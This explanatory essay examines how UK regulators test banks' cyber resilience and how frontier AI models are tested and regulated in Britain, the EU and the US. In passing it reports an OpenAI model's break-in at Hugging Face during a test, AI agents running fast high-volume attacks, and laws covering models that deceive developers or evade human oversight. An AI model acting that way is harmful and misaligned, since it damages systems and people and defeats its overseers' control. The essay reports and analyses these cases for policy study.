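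But Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent do that search, which left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so examining that partner's work more closely might have revealed the problem sooner than searching everything.

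A model can also change after its test. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were about a month old when a newer version completed a range that the earlier one could not. Testers therefore need to repeat their tests after a significant update or when a developer gives an old model new tools.

Incident reports let other organisations learn from a failure without suffering it themselves, or prompt them to look for one they have missed, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. After its July incident, AISI stopped routinely giving models internet access in cyber tests, and on 1 October it published an account of its other security changes and the work still to do. A good report also gives testers a new situation to try on the next model, so they can test for a cause of failure they had not foreseen.

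Testing after release works best for failures that are small, frequent enough to notice and possible to undo. For example, a company whose model wrongly refuses refunds can find the mistake and pay the customers. If a model helps someone bring down a payment system, others can learn from the report, but only after payments have stopped.

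## Testing the banks: a different kind of test

In December 2026 two OpenAI models completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is worrying for anyone who runs a network, but it doesn't show whether a bank's customers could still pay their rent after an attack. British regulators use resilience testing to find out whether a bank or payment system can withstand disruption and recover from it.

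The cause of the disruption matters much less in this kind of test. A payment system might stop because of a criminal with an AI model, a faulty update or a flood in a data centre, and customers need it back just as much in each case. Supervisors can therefore prepare banks for attacks that use the next AI model without knowing how good it will be at hacking.

Baudino, of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, distinguishes penetration tests from stress tests. In a penetration test, testers attack live systems to find weaknesses. A stress test examines how firms would respond and recover if their defences had already failed. UK regulators use both, but their basic requirement is that each firm decides how much disruption it can allow and shows that it can stay within that limit.

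### How long a service can be down

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from disruption to its important services. The rules are based on the premise that firms cannot prevent every disruption. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that a firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption to that service it could accept. The firm must then work out which people, systems and suppliers each service depends on, and test whether it could stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

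The testing is compulsory, but the firm runs it itself. The firm must keep a written self-assessment, and supervisors review its tolerances, scenarios, results and plans for fixing any problems. This review matters because the firm sets its own tolerances and could make them too easy to meet.

Suppose a bank decides that its payments service can be down for at most 24 hours. At 9am on Monday an attacker corrupts its systems. The bank takes three hours to understand the problem, two to decide what to do and 30 to rebuild. Payments resume at 8pm on Tuesday, 11 hours too late. The bank has failed the test, however good its firewall was. To pass next time, it needs to rebuild faster or keep a spare system ready.

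The FPC also has a tolerance for the financial system as a whole. It expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the value date, the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. This can be stricter than a bank's own limit. If the bank in the example lost its payments service at 3pm and restored it at noon the next day, it would be within its 24-hour limit, but payments due on the first day would be late.

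The FPC prefers firms to restore the service, but accepts that this can do harm. If an attacker has altered account balances, a bank that reopens too early may pay out the wrong sums to thousands of people. Firms should therefore prepare and test other ways to limit the damage. One of the FPC's examples is an overdraft that lets customers keep shopping while their bank waits for a delayed payment.

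### Attacking a live bank

CBEST is the regulators' programme of penetration tests for the most important firms, including banks, insurers and clearing houses. Specialists in threat intelligence first work out who might attack the firm and how. An accredited company then simulates an attack on the firm's real systems, within legal and ethical limits, and tries to reach the ones that support its important services. Regulators want to know whether the attackers get in, whether the firm notices and how it responds. Afterwards the firm has to plan how to fix any weaknesses the test found.

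American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes these live attacks as mandatory and contrasts them with the American preference for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack. In 2024 the UK regulators added STAR-FS, a version that is open to a wider range of firms and that firms manage themselves.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports the latest results, which are unflattering. Across 13 assessments, testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, not a whole break-in, and some steps are small, such as collecting employees' names and email addresses from public sources. The figure doesn't show how many of the attacks could have stopped a payment.

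The weaknesses were mostly ordinary. Testers found unpatched systems, weak passwords, and staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. Some networks had so few internal barriers that an intruder could move easily from one part to another, and some alarms were too poorly tuned to catch an attack early.

Attackers can find a password in a spreadsheet without Claude Mythos. Banks already know how to fix such weaknesses, which is encouraging in one way, but AI agents let attackers try the same simple tricks on many organisations with little effort. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a weekly bulletin by the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, described continuing activity by agents in November that was unsophisticated but fast and high in volume. Banks with basic security gaps are badly placed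 to deal with such activity.

In the same CBEST cycle, firms also assessed how well they collect and use intelligence about attackers. On average, they scored themselves above target in every area. They may have been right, since a firm can have good intelligence and still have weak defences, but a regulator relying only on questionnaires would have had a much more favourable picture than the testers provided.

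Like model testing, CBEST is limited by how good the testers are. If they use last year's methods, a bank may look safer than it is. Business Quarter reported in November that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. AISI's work should help, since it shows which parts of an attack a model can already carry out.

### The cyber stress tests

A penetration test examines one firm at a time. The Bank runs cyber stress tests, which it has renamed Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests (CORSTs), to learn how trouble at one firm would affect the others. The FPC uses the findings to judge how resilient the whole sector is. Invited firms may decline, and those that take part draw their own lessons and decide what to repair.

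The most recent test with published findings, from 2024, covered wholesale services, which financial firms and large businesses use to settle transactions with one another. The Bank asked providers and users of these services to model a cyber-attack that disrupted settlement. The scenario had three versions, according to the news service FIN: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack.

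A suspected attack may be the hardest of these to handle. If a bank cuts its connection to an infected firm, it protects itself but stops payments between them, and if it stays connected, it may be infected too. It has to choose before anyone knows what has happened. Participants supplied data and discussed their decisions in workshops, and the Bank looked at how the disruption might spread through financial losses, operations and a loss of confidence.

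FIN reports that the participants modelled scenarios well and had mature plans for responding, but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how the effects of an attack could lead to financial instability.

The test also showed that some workarounds are less useful than they sound. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) explains that wholesale payments can be so complex and specialised that a customer cannot simply move them to another provider. The test also let participants consider in a workshop, rather than during an attack, whether a bank that put the most important payments first would be treating its other customers unfairly. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that the FCA confirmed how its rules on fair treatment apply when firms prioritise transactions to protect financial stability.

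The Bank launched its next test in April 2026, with a scenario in which a cloud provider fails. It expects to publish the findings in summer 2027, about 15 months later. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow roughly ninefold in 15 months, and a model test that took that long would be out of date when it was published. The results of a resilience test stay useful for longer, because a bank that can manage without its cloud provider for two days can do so whatever caused the failure.

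### What frontier AI has changed

Resilience tests still depend on assumptions about how bad an attack could be. In his July letter to MPs, Bailey wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. Firms must stay within their tolerances in all such scenarios, so the same rule requires more of them as worse attacks become plausible.

Regulators now expect several firms to be in trouble at once, because so many share suppliers and software. In August, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, Bailey told firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin reported.

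Testing firms separately can hide this danger. Suppose five banks each have a tolerance of 24 hours and rely on the same contractor to rebuild their systems. The contractor needs 20 hours for each bank and can work on two at a time. Every bank passes its own test. If an attacker hits all five at once, two recover after 20 hours, two after 40 and the last after 60, so three of the five exceed their tolerance.

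Bailey told MPs that frontier AI might also leave firms less time to identify, contain and recover from an attack. If a bank takes three hours to notice an intruder, it has 30 computers to repair if the intruder takes over ten an hour, and 300 if the intruder works ten times as fast. A bank that notices attacks as quickly as before could therefore take much longer to recover.

He also raised the possibility of requiring better means of recovery for the most critical services. His first example was "bare metal" rebuilding in an isolated environment. An ordinary recovery reinstalls whatever is damaged and keeps the rest, which is risky if the attacker may have hidden something in what remains. In a bare metal recovery, the firm rebuilds the operating system, applications and data from scratch, without relying on equipment or back-ups that the attacker may have reached. *Bolstering resilience*,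 by the accountancy firm MHA, says it is vital to be able to test this kind of recovery.

The main drawback is how long it takes to restore the data. If a bank has two million gigabytes of data and can restore ten gigabytes a second (both figures are invented), it needs about 56 hours to restore everything. If it starts with the 5% that its payments service depends on, it can restore that data in under three hours. According to MHA, some firms already plan their recovery in this order. The bank must know beforehand which 5% it needs, and this is one reason regulators make firms map their services.

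Bailey's other example was a stand-in facility, a separate system that provides a minimum level of service while the main one is down. It might handle wages and card payments but not mortgage applications. It must differ enough from the main system that one flaw doesn't disable both, which makes it expensive to build and maintain.

Neither idea is new. In October 2025 the regulators described firms that could rebuild critical systems, restore data from back-ups that nobody can alter, and keep a facility separate from their main systems. Many were testing whether they could switch to a third site or a stand-in service, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery*. In July Bailey was considering whether to expect this more generally, but he had not decided.

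In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on managing cyber risk, which is open for comment until 26 February 2027. The guidance clarifies how existing rules apply and adds no new ones, Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. Katharine Braddick, who runs the PRA, said that regulators need confidence that firms can "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents" as well as keep attackers out. The FCA had received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the previous year and a half, though that doesn't show how many involved AI.

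In July 2026 the Bank also launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, together with the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that the most important UK-headquartered banks and market infrastructures can share what they have learned from using frontier AI for defence. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) states that the forum's articles create no new expectations for firms and that some will soon be out of date. One of them, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, is about harnesses, the software around a model that controls what the model can see and do. OpenAI's experience at Hugging Face shows why a bank that lets a model search its systems for flaws needs a good harness.

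Two larger exercises are planned. In December 2026, the authorities themselves will practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. The 2027 stress test will then include a frontier AI scenario. Earlier tests came two years apart, so the Bank appears to be speeding up.

### Testing the AI that financial firms use

Financial firms also use AI, and a bank's own trading agent could cause trouble without any attacker. The Bank's simulations of herding address this danger. Breeden (2026) explained in her April letter to MPs, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the simulations are meant to find out when AI agents would behave alike and so worsen a market fall.

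A simple example shows the danger. Ten funds each use an agent to trade the same share, and each agent's selling lowers the price by one percentage point. If all ten agents are set to sell once the price has fallen by 3%, an initial fall of 3% triggers them all and the price ends up 13% down. If instead the first agent is set to sell at 3%, the next at 6%, the next at 9% and so on, the same initial fall triggers only the first agent, and the selling stops with the price 4% down.

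No agent in the example is faulty. A test of any one of them alone would show it sensibly limiting its owner's losses, so an ordinary model test would miss the problem. Real agents are more complicated. They might learn to avoid selling at the same time as the others, or they might all have learned the same habits from the same underlying model. The purpose of the simulations is to find out which. The Bank may also examine whether changing the agents' objectives to take some account of the public interest would reduce herding. Breeden's letter gave no results.

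Breeden was replying partly to the Treasury Committee's demand for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. She agreed such tests were valuable, but said the Bank would include AI scenarios in its broader stress testing. The 2027 test will partly meet the MPs' demand, though it concerns cyber-attacks and interrupted services more than a fall in share prices.

The FCA tests firms' own AI in a more cooperative way. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms at an early stage computing power and data to experiment with AI. AI Live Testing offers the regulator's help to firms that are ready to try an AI system with real customers. Both schemes are voluntary, and firms join because they want to launch a product. The schemes are therefore likely to attract careful firms and miss the ones that most need watching.

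The Bank's publications on these schemes concern demand for them. Breeden and Woods (2026) wrote to ministers in April, when Sam Woods ran the PRA, and reported on meetings with banks and insurers about AI. Most participants saw no need for a similar sandbox at the Bank because they thought the FCA's schemes were enough. These views help decide whether to build another sandbox, but they do not show how well the firms' AI performed.

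### Tests that a supervisor can demand

In his July letter to the Daily Mail, Bailey wrote that firms must strengthen their detection and response, patch faster and be able to recover. He added that "we require that banks prove to us that they can do this", and named stress tests and penetration testing as the means. He was defending the Bank's record on cyber-attacks, but he also summed up how testing works in banking, where the supervisor can demand a test and the bank has to prove its ability.

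"Require" is too strong for some of these tests. A bank has to test its important services and may have to undergo CBEST, but it can decline an invitation to a cyber stress test. That invitation comes from the organisation that supervises the bank and judges whether it holds enough capital against operational failures, so most banks would think hard before refusing. AISI has no comparable power over AI developers.

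Bank supervisors can also act on the result. If CBEST testers find that a bank's staff keep passwords in spreadsheets, the bank has to plan a repair and supervisors can check that it happens. AISI can tell the developer and warn everyone else if it finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

This is a problem for Bailey's proposal to test first and perhaps regulate later. Bank testing is largely a regulatory tool, and much of its force comes from legal powers that regulators had before they ran the tests. Without such powers, tests of AI models would be weaker than the bank tests he is used to.

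But the history of the cyber stress tests gives him some support. By 2021 the FPC had set a tolerance for payments. In the 2022 test, firms modelled an attack that corrupted the data in a retail payments system. The findings showed that giving customers credit could matter as much as finding another way to send their money, and the FPC then revised its tolerance to allow for such measures. Regulators already had power over the banks, but they needed the test to learn what to ask of them.

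## What regulation already exists, and what would be new

The more formal regulatory framework that Bailey wrote might come later would apply to the companies that build frontier models. Banks that use AI already have a formal framework, most of it older than the technology. People use the word "regulation" for both, so they can disagree about whether Britain regulates AI because one person is thinking of a bank and another of OpenAI.

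### Rules that never mention AI

The law firm Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains that Britain does not yet impose AI-specific regulation on financial firms. Regulators instead tell firms what they must achieve and let them choose the technology. A bank that treats a customer unfairly breaks the same rules whether the decision came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network.

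The PRA's principles for managing model risk, published in 2023, come closest to dealing with AI directly. A "model" here is any quantitative method, even a simple formula, that turns data into an estimate or a decision. The PRA expects a bank to list its models, rank them by how much damage an error could do, put someone in charge, have people who did not build a model check it, and limit the use of models with known weaknesses. These supervisory expectations apply to banks, mostly larger ones, that calculate their capital with their own models. Breeden told MPs that the PRA had deliberately included points relevant to AI and planned to build on them in 2026.

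The independent check is the hardest part to apply to AI. Someone checking an old-fashioned credit formula can read its 20 or so numbers and ask why each is there. Nobody can do that with a frontier model, and its developer may not let a bank see inside it. The checker has to test how the model behaves instead, and a test that finds no problems rules out less than people tend to think. In October 2025 the PRA discussed this with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it regulates, including how far a bank must be able to explain a model and how to monitor it in use.

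The operational resilience rules apply to AI through the services that depend on it. If a bank uses an AI model to approve payments, it needs a way to keep approving them within its tolerance when the model is down.

The FCA also relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Linklaters suggests the duty could push firms to be open about their use of AI and to make sure it does not discriminate against vulnerable customers.

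Senior bankers are personally accountable under all these rules. Since 2016, they have had to hold written statements of what they are responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI model can't hold a senior manager's post, so the bank can't shift responsibility to it.

It is less clear how well the manager must understand the model. MPs on the Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to answer this by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). No manager could follow every calculation inside a large model, and a rule requiring this would amount to a ban on using one. But a manager has probably not taken reasonable steps if they don't know what the model decides, how the bank tested it or how to switch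 it off.

### A credit model fails

Suppose a bank buys a system that decides who gets a £5,000 personal loan. The supplier built it on an American company's frontier model and runs it on Google's cloud. In March the American company replaces the model with a newer version, which treats occasional overtime as regular pay and a short address history as a bad sign. The bank makes 2,000 of these loans a month. The share of borrowers who fail to repay rises from 3% to 8%, and nobody notices for six months.

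By September the bank has made 12,000 loans, of which 960 will go bad instead of 360. Even if it recovers nothing, the extra 600 bad loans cost it £3m, which a large bank can easily absorb. The harm is more serious for the 600 people who borrowed money they could not repay. The system has also turned away reliable applicants, many of whom had recently moved to Britain.

| What went wrong | Who answers | To whom | Under what |
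|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the new version | The bank, and perhaps the manager responsible for model risk | The PRA | Model risk principles; senior managers' accountability |
| People borrowed more than they could afford | The bank | The FCA; the Financial Ombudsman Service, if customers complain | Lending rules; the Consumer Duty |
| The system may have disadvantaged people of some nationalities | The bank | The courts, if applicants sue | The Equality Act 2010 |
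| The supplier changed the system without warning | The supplier | The bank | Their contract |
| The new model was worse at judging credit | The American developer | Its own customer, the supplier | Their contract |

The PRA would care less about the £3m than about what else the bank was running without checks. The manager might have a defence if he had ordered a test of every update and his staff had ignored him, but the bank would not, because firms remain responsible for managing risks from their suppliers.

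The developer's row lists no financial regulator. That seems reasonable here, because the developer made a general-purpose model and the bank chose to use it for lending. A bank can test a credit system on its past loans and stop using it if the results are bad, but it can't decide whether a criminal uses a model to attack it.

### What designation covers

If an outage in Google's cloud took down the lending system, the critical third parties regime would apply. The bank would still have to keep its important services within their tolerances, but Google's cloud business would also answer to the regulators for its own resilience.

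The Treasury designated its first four critical third parties under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Each designation applies to a particular legal entity. Google's covers Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Amazon's covers Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, which are regional cloud businesses, not the laboratories that train the companies' models.

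A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which require integrity, skill and care, prudence, effective risk management, responsible organisation and openness with regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares these rules to the high-level principles for financial firms. The company must also communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident.

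The Treasury could designate an AI developer. Breeden told MPs that an AI provider might qualify if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability, and the law does not limit the number of designations. If half the country's banks came to depend on Claude for their security, Anthropic would be an obvious candidate. Regulators could then ask what would happen to the banks if Claude stopped working, but they still could not use the regime to ask whether Claude might break into a bank.

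The regime also took a long time to arrive. HM Treasury (2024) traces it to the FPC, which began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. The government announced its plan in 2022, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The first designations followed 18 months later. Cloud services change slowly enough for the regime to still be useful, but a rule about one generation of AI models would have been obsolete before it applied to any company.

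### The joint statement of May 2026

In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber-attacks, which warned that the models could already outdo a skilled practitioner at lower cost. The statement created no new legal duties. The PRA and the FCA normally have to consult before they make rules, and the Treasury cannot add to a bank's obligations by signing a warning.

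It may still change how the existing duties apply. The senior managers' regime and the resilience rules depend on what a sensible firm could have foreseen. Before May, a bank that took three months to fix a serious flaw might have argued that few criminals had the skill to exploit it. That argument would be much harder to make after all three authorities had publicly said that a model could supply the skill. A firm that was already fixing its flaws quickly had nothing new to do.

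### "Wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee said relying on existing rules was not enough. More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI by then, according to evidence cited in Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs argued that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

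The committee wanted AI stress tests, which the Bank has partly agreed to, and practical guidance from the FCA on how consumer protection and senior managers' accountability apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. It did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow, and it told the FPC to issue a formal recommendation if necessary.

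Eight days after MPs told the Bank that it was doing too little about the dangers of AI, the Chancellor and two other ministers wrote to ask it to do more to support adoption. They asked how the regulators would enable safe AI innovation and requested an annual report on how their approach had helped growth.

Breeden replied to the committee on 1 April, rejecting its description and listing what the Bank had done. The Bank had published a discussion paper with the FCA in 2022 and the model risk principles in 2023. It surveyed firms every two years and had set up a consortium with industry to study problems such as dependence on a few AI providers. An industry taskforce supported by the Bank had written two scenarios for firms to test themselves against, in which attackers used new AI technology. She said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

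Most of the Bank's work on this list consists of studying, discussing and monitoring, which is roughly what the MPs were complaining about. The main exceptions are the 2023 principles and the rules for critical third parties, though in April the third-party rules did not yet apply to anybody. The Bank and the MPs disagreed less about what the Bank had done than about whether close monitoring was a form of action.

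The Bank had a reasonable case for patience. The FPC had found that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, and rules written before a danger appears can easily address the wrong one. But the FPC also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and new powers can take a long time to put in place, as they did under the critical third parties regime. A regulator that waits for clear evidence may then need several more years before it can act.

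In July, the Treasury made its first four critical third party designations, which gave the committee part of what it wanted. The MPs had asked for AI providers as well as cloud providers, but so far the Treasury has designated companies only for their cloud and technology services. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) connects the designations to the committee's recommendation, although Treasury officials had been gathering evidence for them since at least December 2025.

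Mythos appeared within days of Breeden's letter. The Bank's FPC had already listed AI's effect on cyber threats among its four areas of concern. But neither the model risk principles nor the Consumer Duty restricts a model run by someone outside the regulated firms.

### What the banks wanted

The Bank also had support from the industry. In late 2025 it held three round tables, one each with smaller and UK-focused banks, the largest international banks, and insurers. Breeden and Woods reported that most participants did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules.

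They had an obvious interest in that answer, since they would have had to pay to comply with any new rules. The Bank had also convened the meetings to find out what was holding firms back from adopting AI, so participants were unlikely to ask for more rules. They all came from regulated firms, and borrowers whom a model had wrongly refused might have answered differently.

Their view still deserves some weight, because they know the existing rules in detail and a firm that found those rules impossible to apply to AI would have had a reason to ask for clearer ones. Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper also saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, though some thought live guidance or examples of good practice would help. But both groups were talking about their own use of AI, and the round tables took place before Mythos, so their views are poor evidence on whether anyone should regulate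 the developers.

### The European Union's testing duty

Developers who sell frontier models in the European Union must already by law test them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This term covers large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, so it is much broader than the FPC's concern about trouble spreading through banks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to the category.

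The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also cover the largest open-weight models, whose parameters are published.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, eight weeks before Bailey's article. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

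Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. They run the tests themselves and the regulator checks their work, much as British supervisors do with a bank's resilience tests. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, but a code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail, including a commitment to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

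Bailey's proposal to test first and introduce a formal framework later therefore fits Britain better than the EU, where the framework came first and made testing compulsory. It is too early to judge how well the EU's approach works, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1bn of damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.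 They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not on sale.

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the law does not prescribe any particular test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A cautious company that promises a lot could therefore break the law more easily than a careless one that promises as little as it can. SB 53 gives no state official the power to test a model or to delay or block its release.

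Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control of a model counts as one only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

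New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets up an office to oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. No financial regulator in Britain has an equivalent role.

Both laws have an opponent in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

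| Law on frontier developers | Status in December 2026 | Must developers test? | Who enforces it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, enforceable since August | Yes | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m |
| California SB 53 | In force since January | They must publish their approach, follow it and report results | State attorney general | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | State attorney general, with the new office | $1m, or $3m for a repeat |
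| United Kingdom | No such law | No | Nobody | None |

### Britain since 2024

Labour promised a law of this kind before it won the July 2024 general election. Its manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, said ministers would seek to establish suitable requirements, but no AI bill followed.

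More than two years later, on 18 November, a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents or prevail when it disagrees with a developer about safety.

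AISI's access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The request interrupted AISI's access even though the companies had not fallen out with it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

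The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several concern the control that Bailey wants society to keep: there is no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a deployment. Other gaps go beyond testing, such as who pays when a model causes harm and how the law protects employees who speak out. The committee also wanted developers to have a general legal duty to prevent harm.

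Ministers have moved towards some of this, though it is hard to say how far. Narayan told the committee in a September letter that he was still considering the full range of interventions. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared AISI's experts to the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The comparison supports Bailey's belief that a government needs expertise, but it fits less well with his case for testing before regulating, because the factory laws came before the inspectors.

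The most likely vehicle is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said it would explore using the bill and the rules around it to deal with AI incidents, near misses and AI systems that evade human oversight.

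A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives a more alarming account, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill might cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

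Smith was criticising the amendment, and probably described the most that ministers could do with it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the power could be broad and its purpose modest. Developers' obligations depend on regulations that ministers have not yet written. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. The bill was still not law at the end of that month.

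Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has meanwhile put international agreement first. On 30 November he said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which is very close to what Bailey wanted testing to establish. Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, which they can decline.

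On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, as a normal part of development. She contrasted AISI's £80m a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2tn, about 25,000 times as much. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued most frontier models come from the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without access to the technology it needs for its defence.

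Companies do sometimes keep models out of a market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so the figures can't show how many more models it would lose by requiring tests.

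## Can testing come before regulation?

Even if all of Bailey's premises are true, his conclusion could be wrong. Testing before there is a formal framework works only if developers voluntarily hand over their models, somebody acts on bad results, and people agree on what counts as a bad result.

The meaning of "start" also matters. AISI has tested models since 2023, so Britain had been testing without a law for about three years when Bailey wrote. If he wanted a trial period before anyone decided about regulation, Britain has arguably had one. The internationally coordinated testing he proposed in July would be bigger, but very little of it exists yet.

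### The case for testing first

Legislators who write rules before they understand a technology may regulate the wrong part of it. For example, a law that seemed sensible at the start of 2026 might have required developers to test every model before its public release. That law would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

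Rules that rely on numbers can also go out of date. California's law, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 calculations. If the calculations needed for a given ability halved each year (an invented rate), then in two years a new model could match one at the threshold with a quarter of the calculations, and so fall below it.

Regulators still have to correct their rules for banks, which they have dealt with for generations, and they have dealt with frontier models for only about three years. At the Mansion House, Bailey said the Bank should never claim that all its rules were perfectly formed, and mentioned that it had changed its capital rules the week before to remove some anomalies.

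This is a good argument against detailed rules on what a safe model looks like, but a much weaker one against rules on who may examine a model, who must report an accident and who may delay a launch. A fire inspector needs the right to enter a building before anyone knows what is wrong inside. Similarly, a law could require developers to give AISI every new model six weeks before launch, even if no one has yet worked out how models fail.

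Tests can also begin much sooner than laws. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model, while the regime for critical third parties took nine years to get from the first monitoring to the first designation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slow lawmaking to Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello, even as two hobbits try to rouse him and an army cuts down his forest. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

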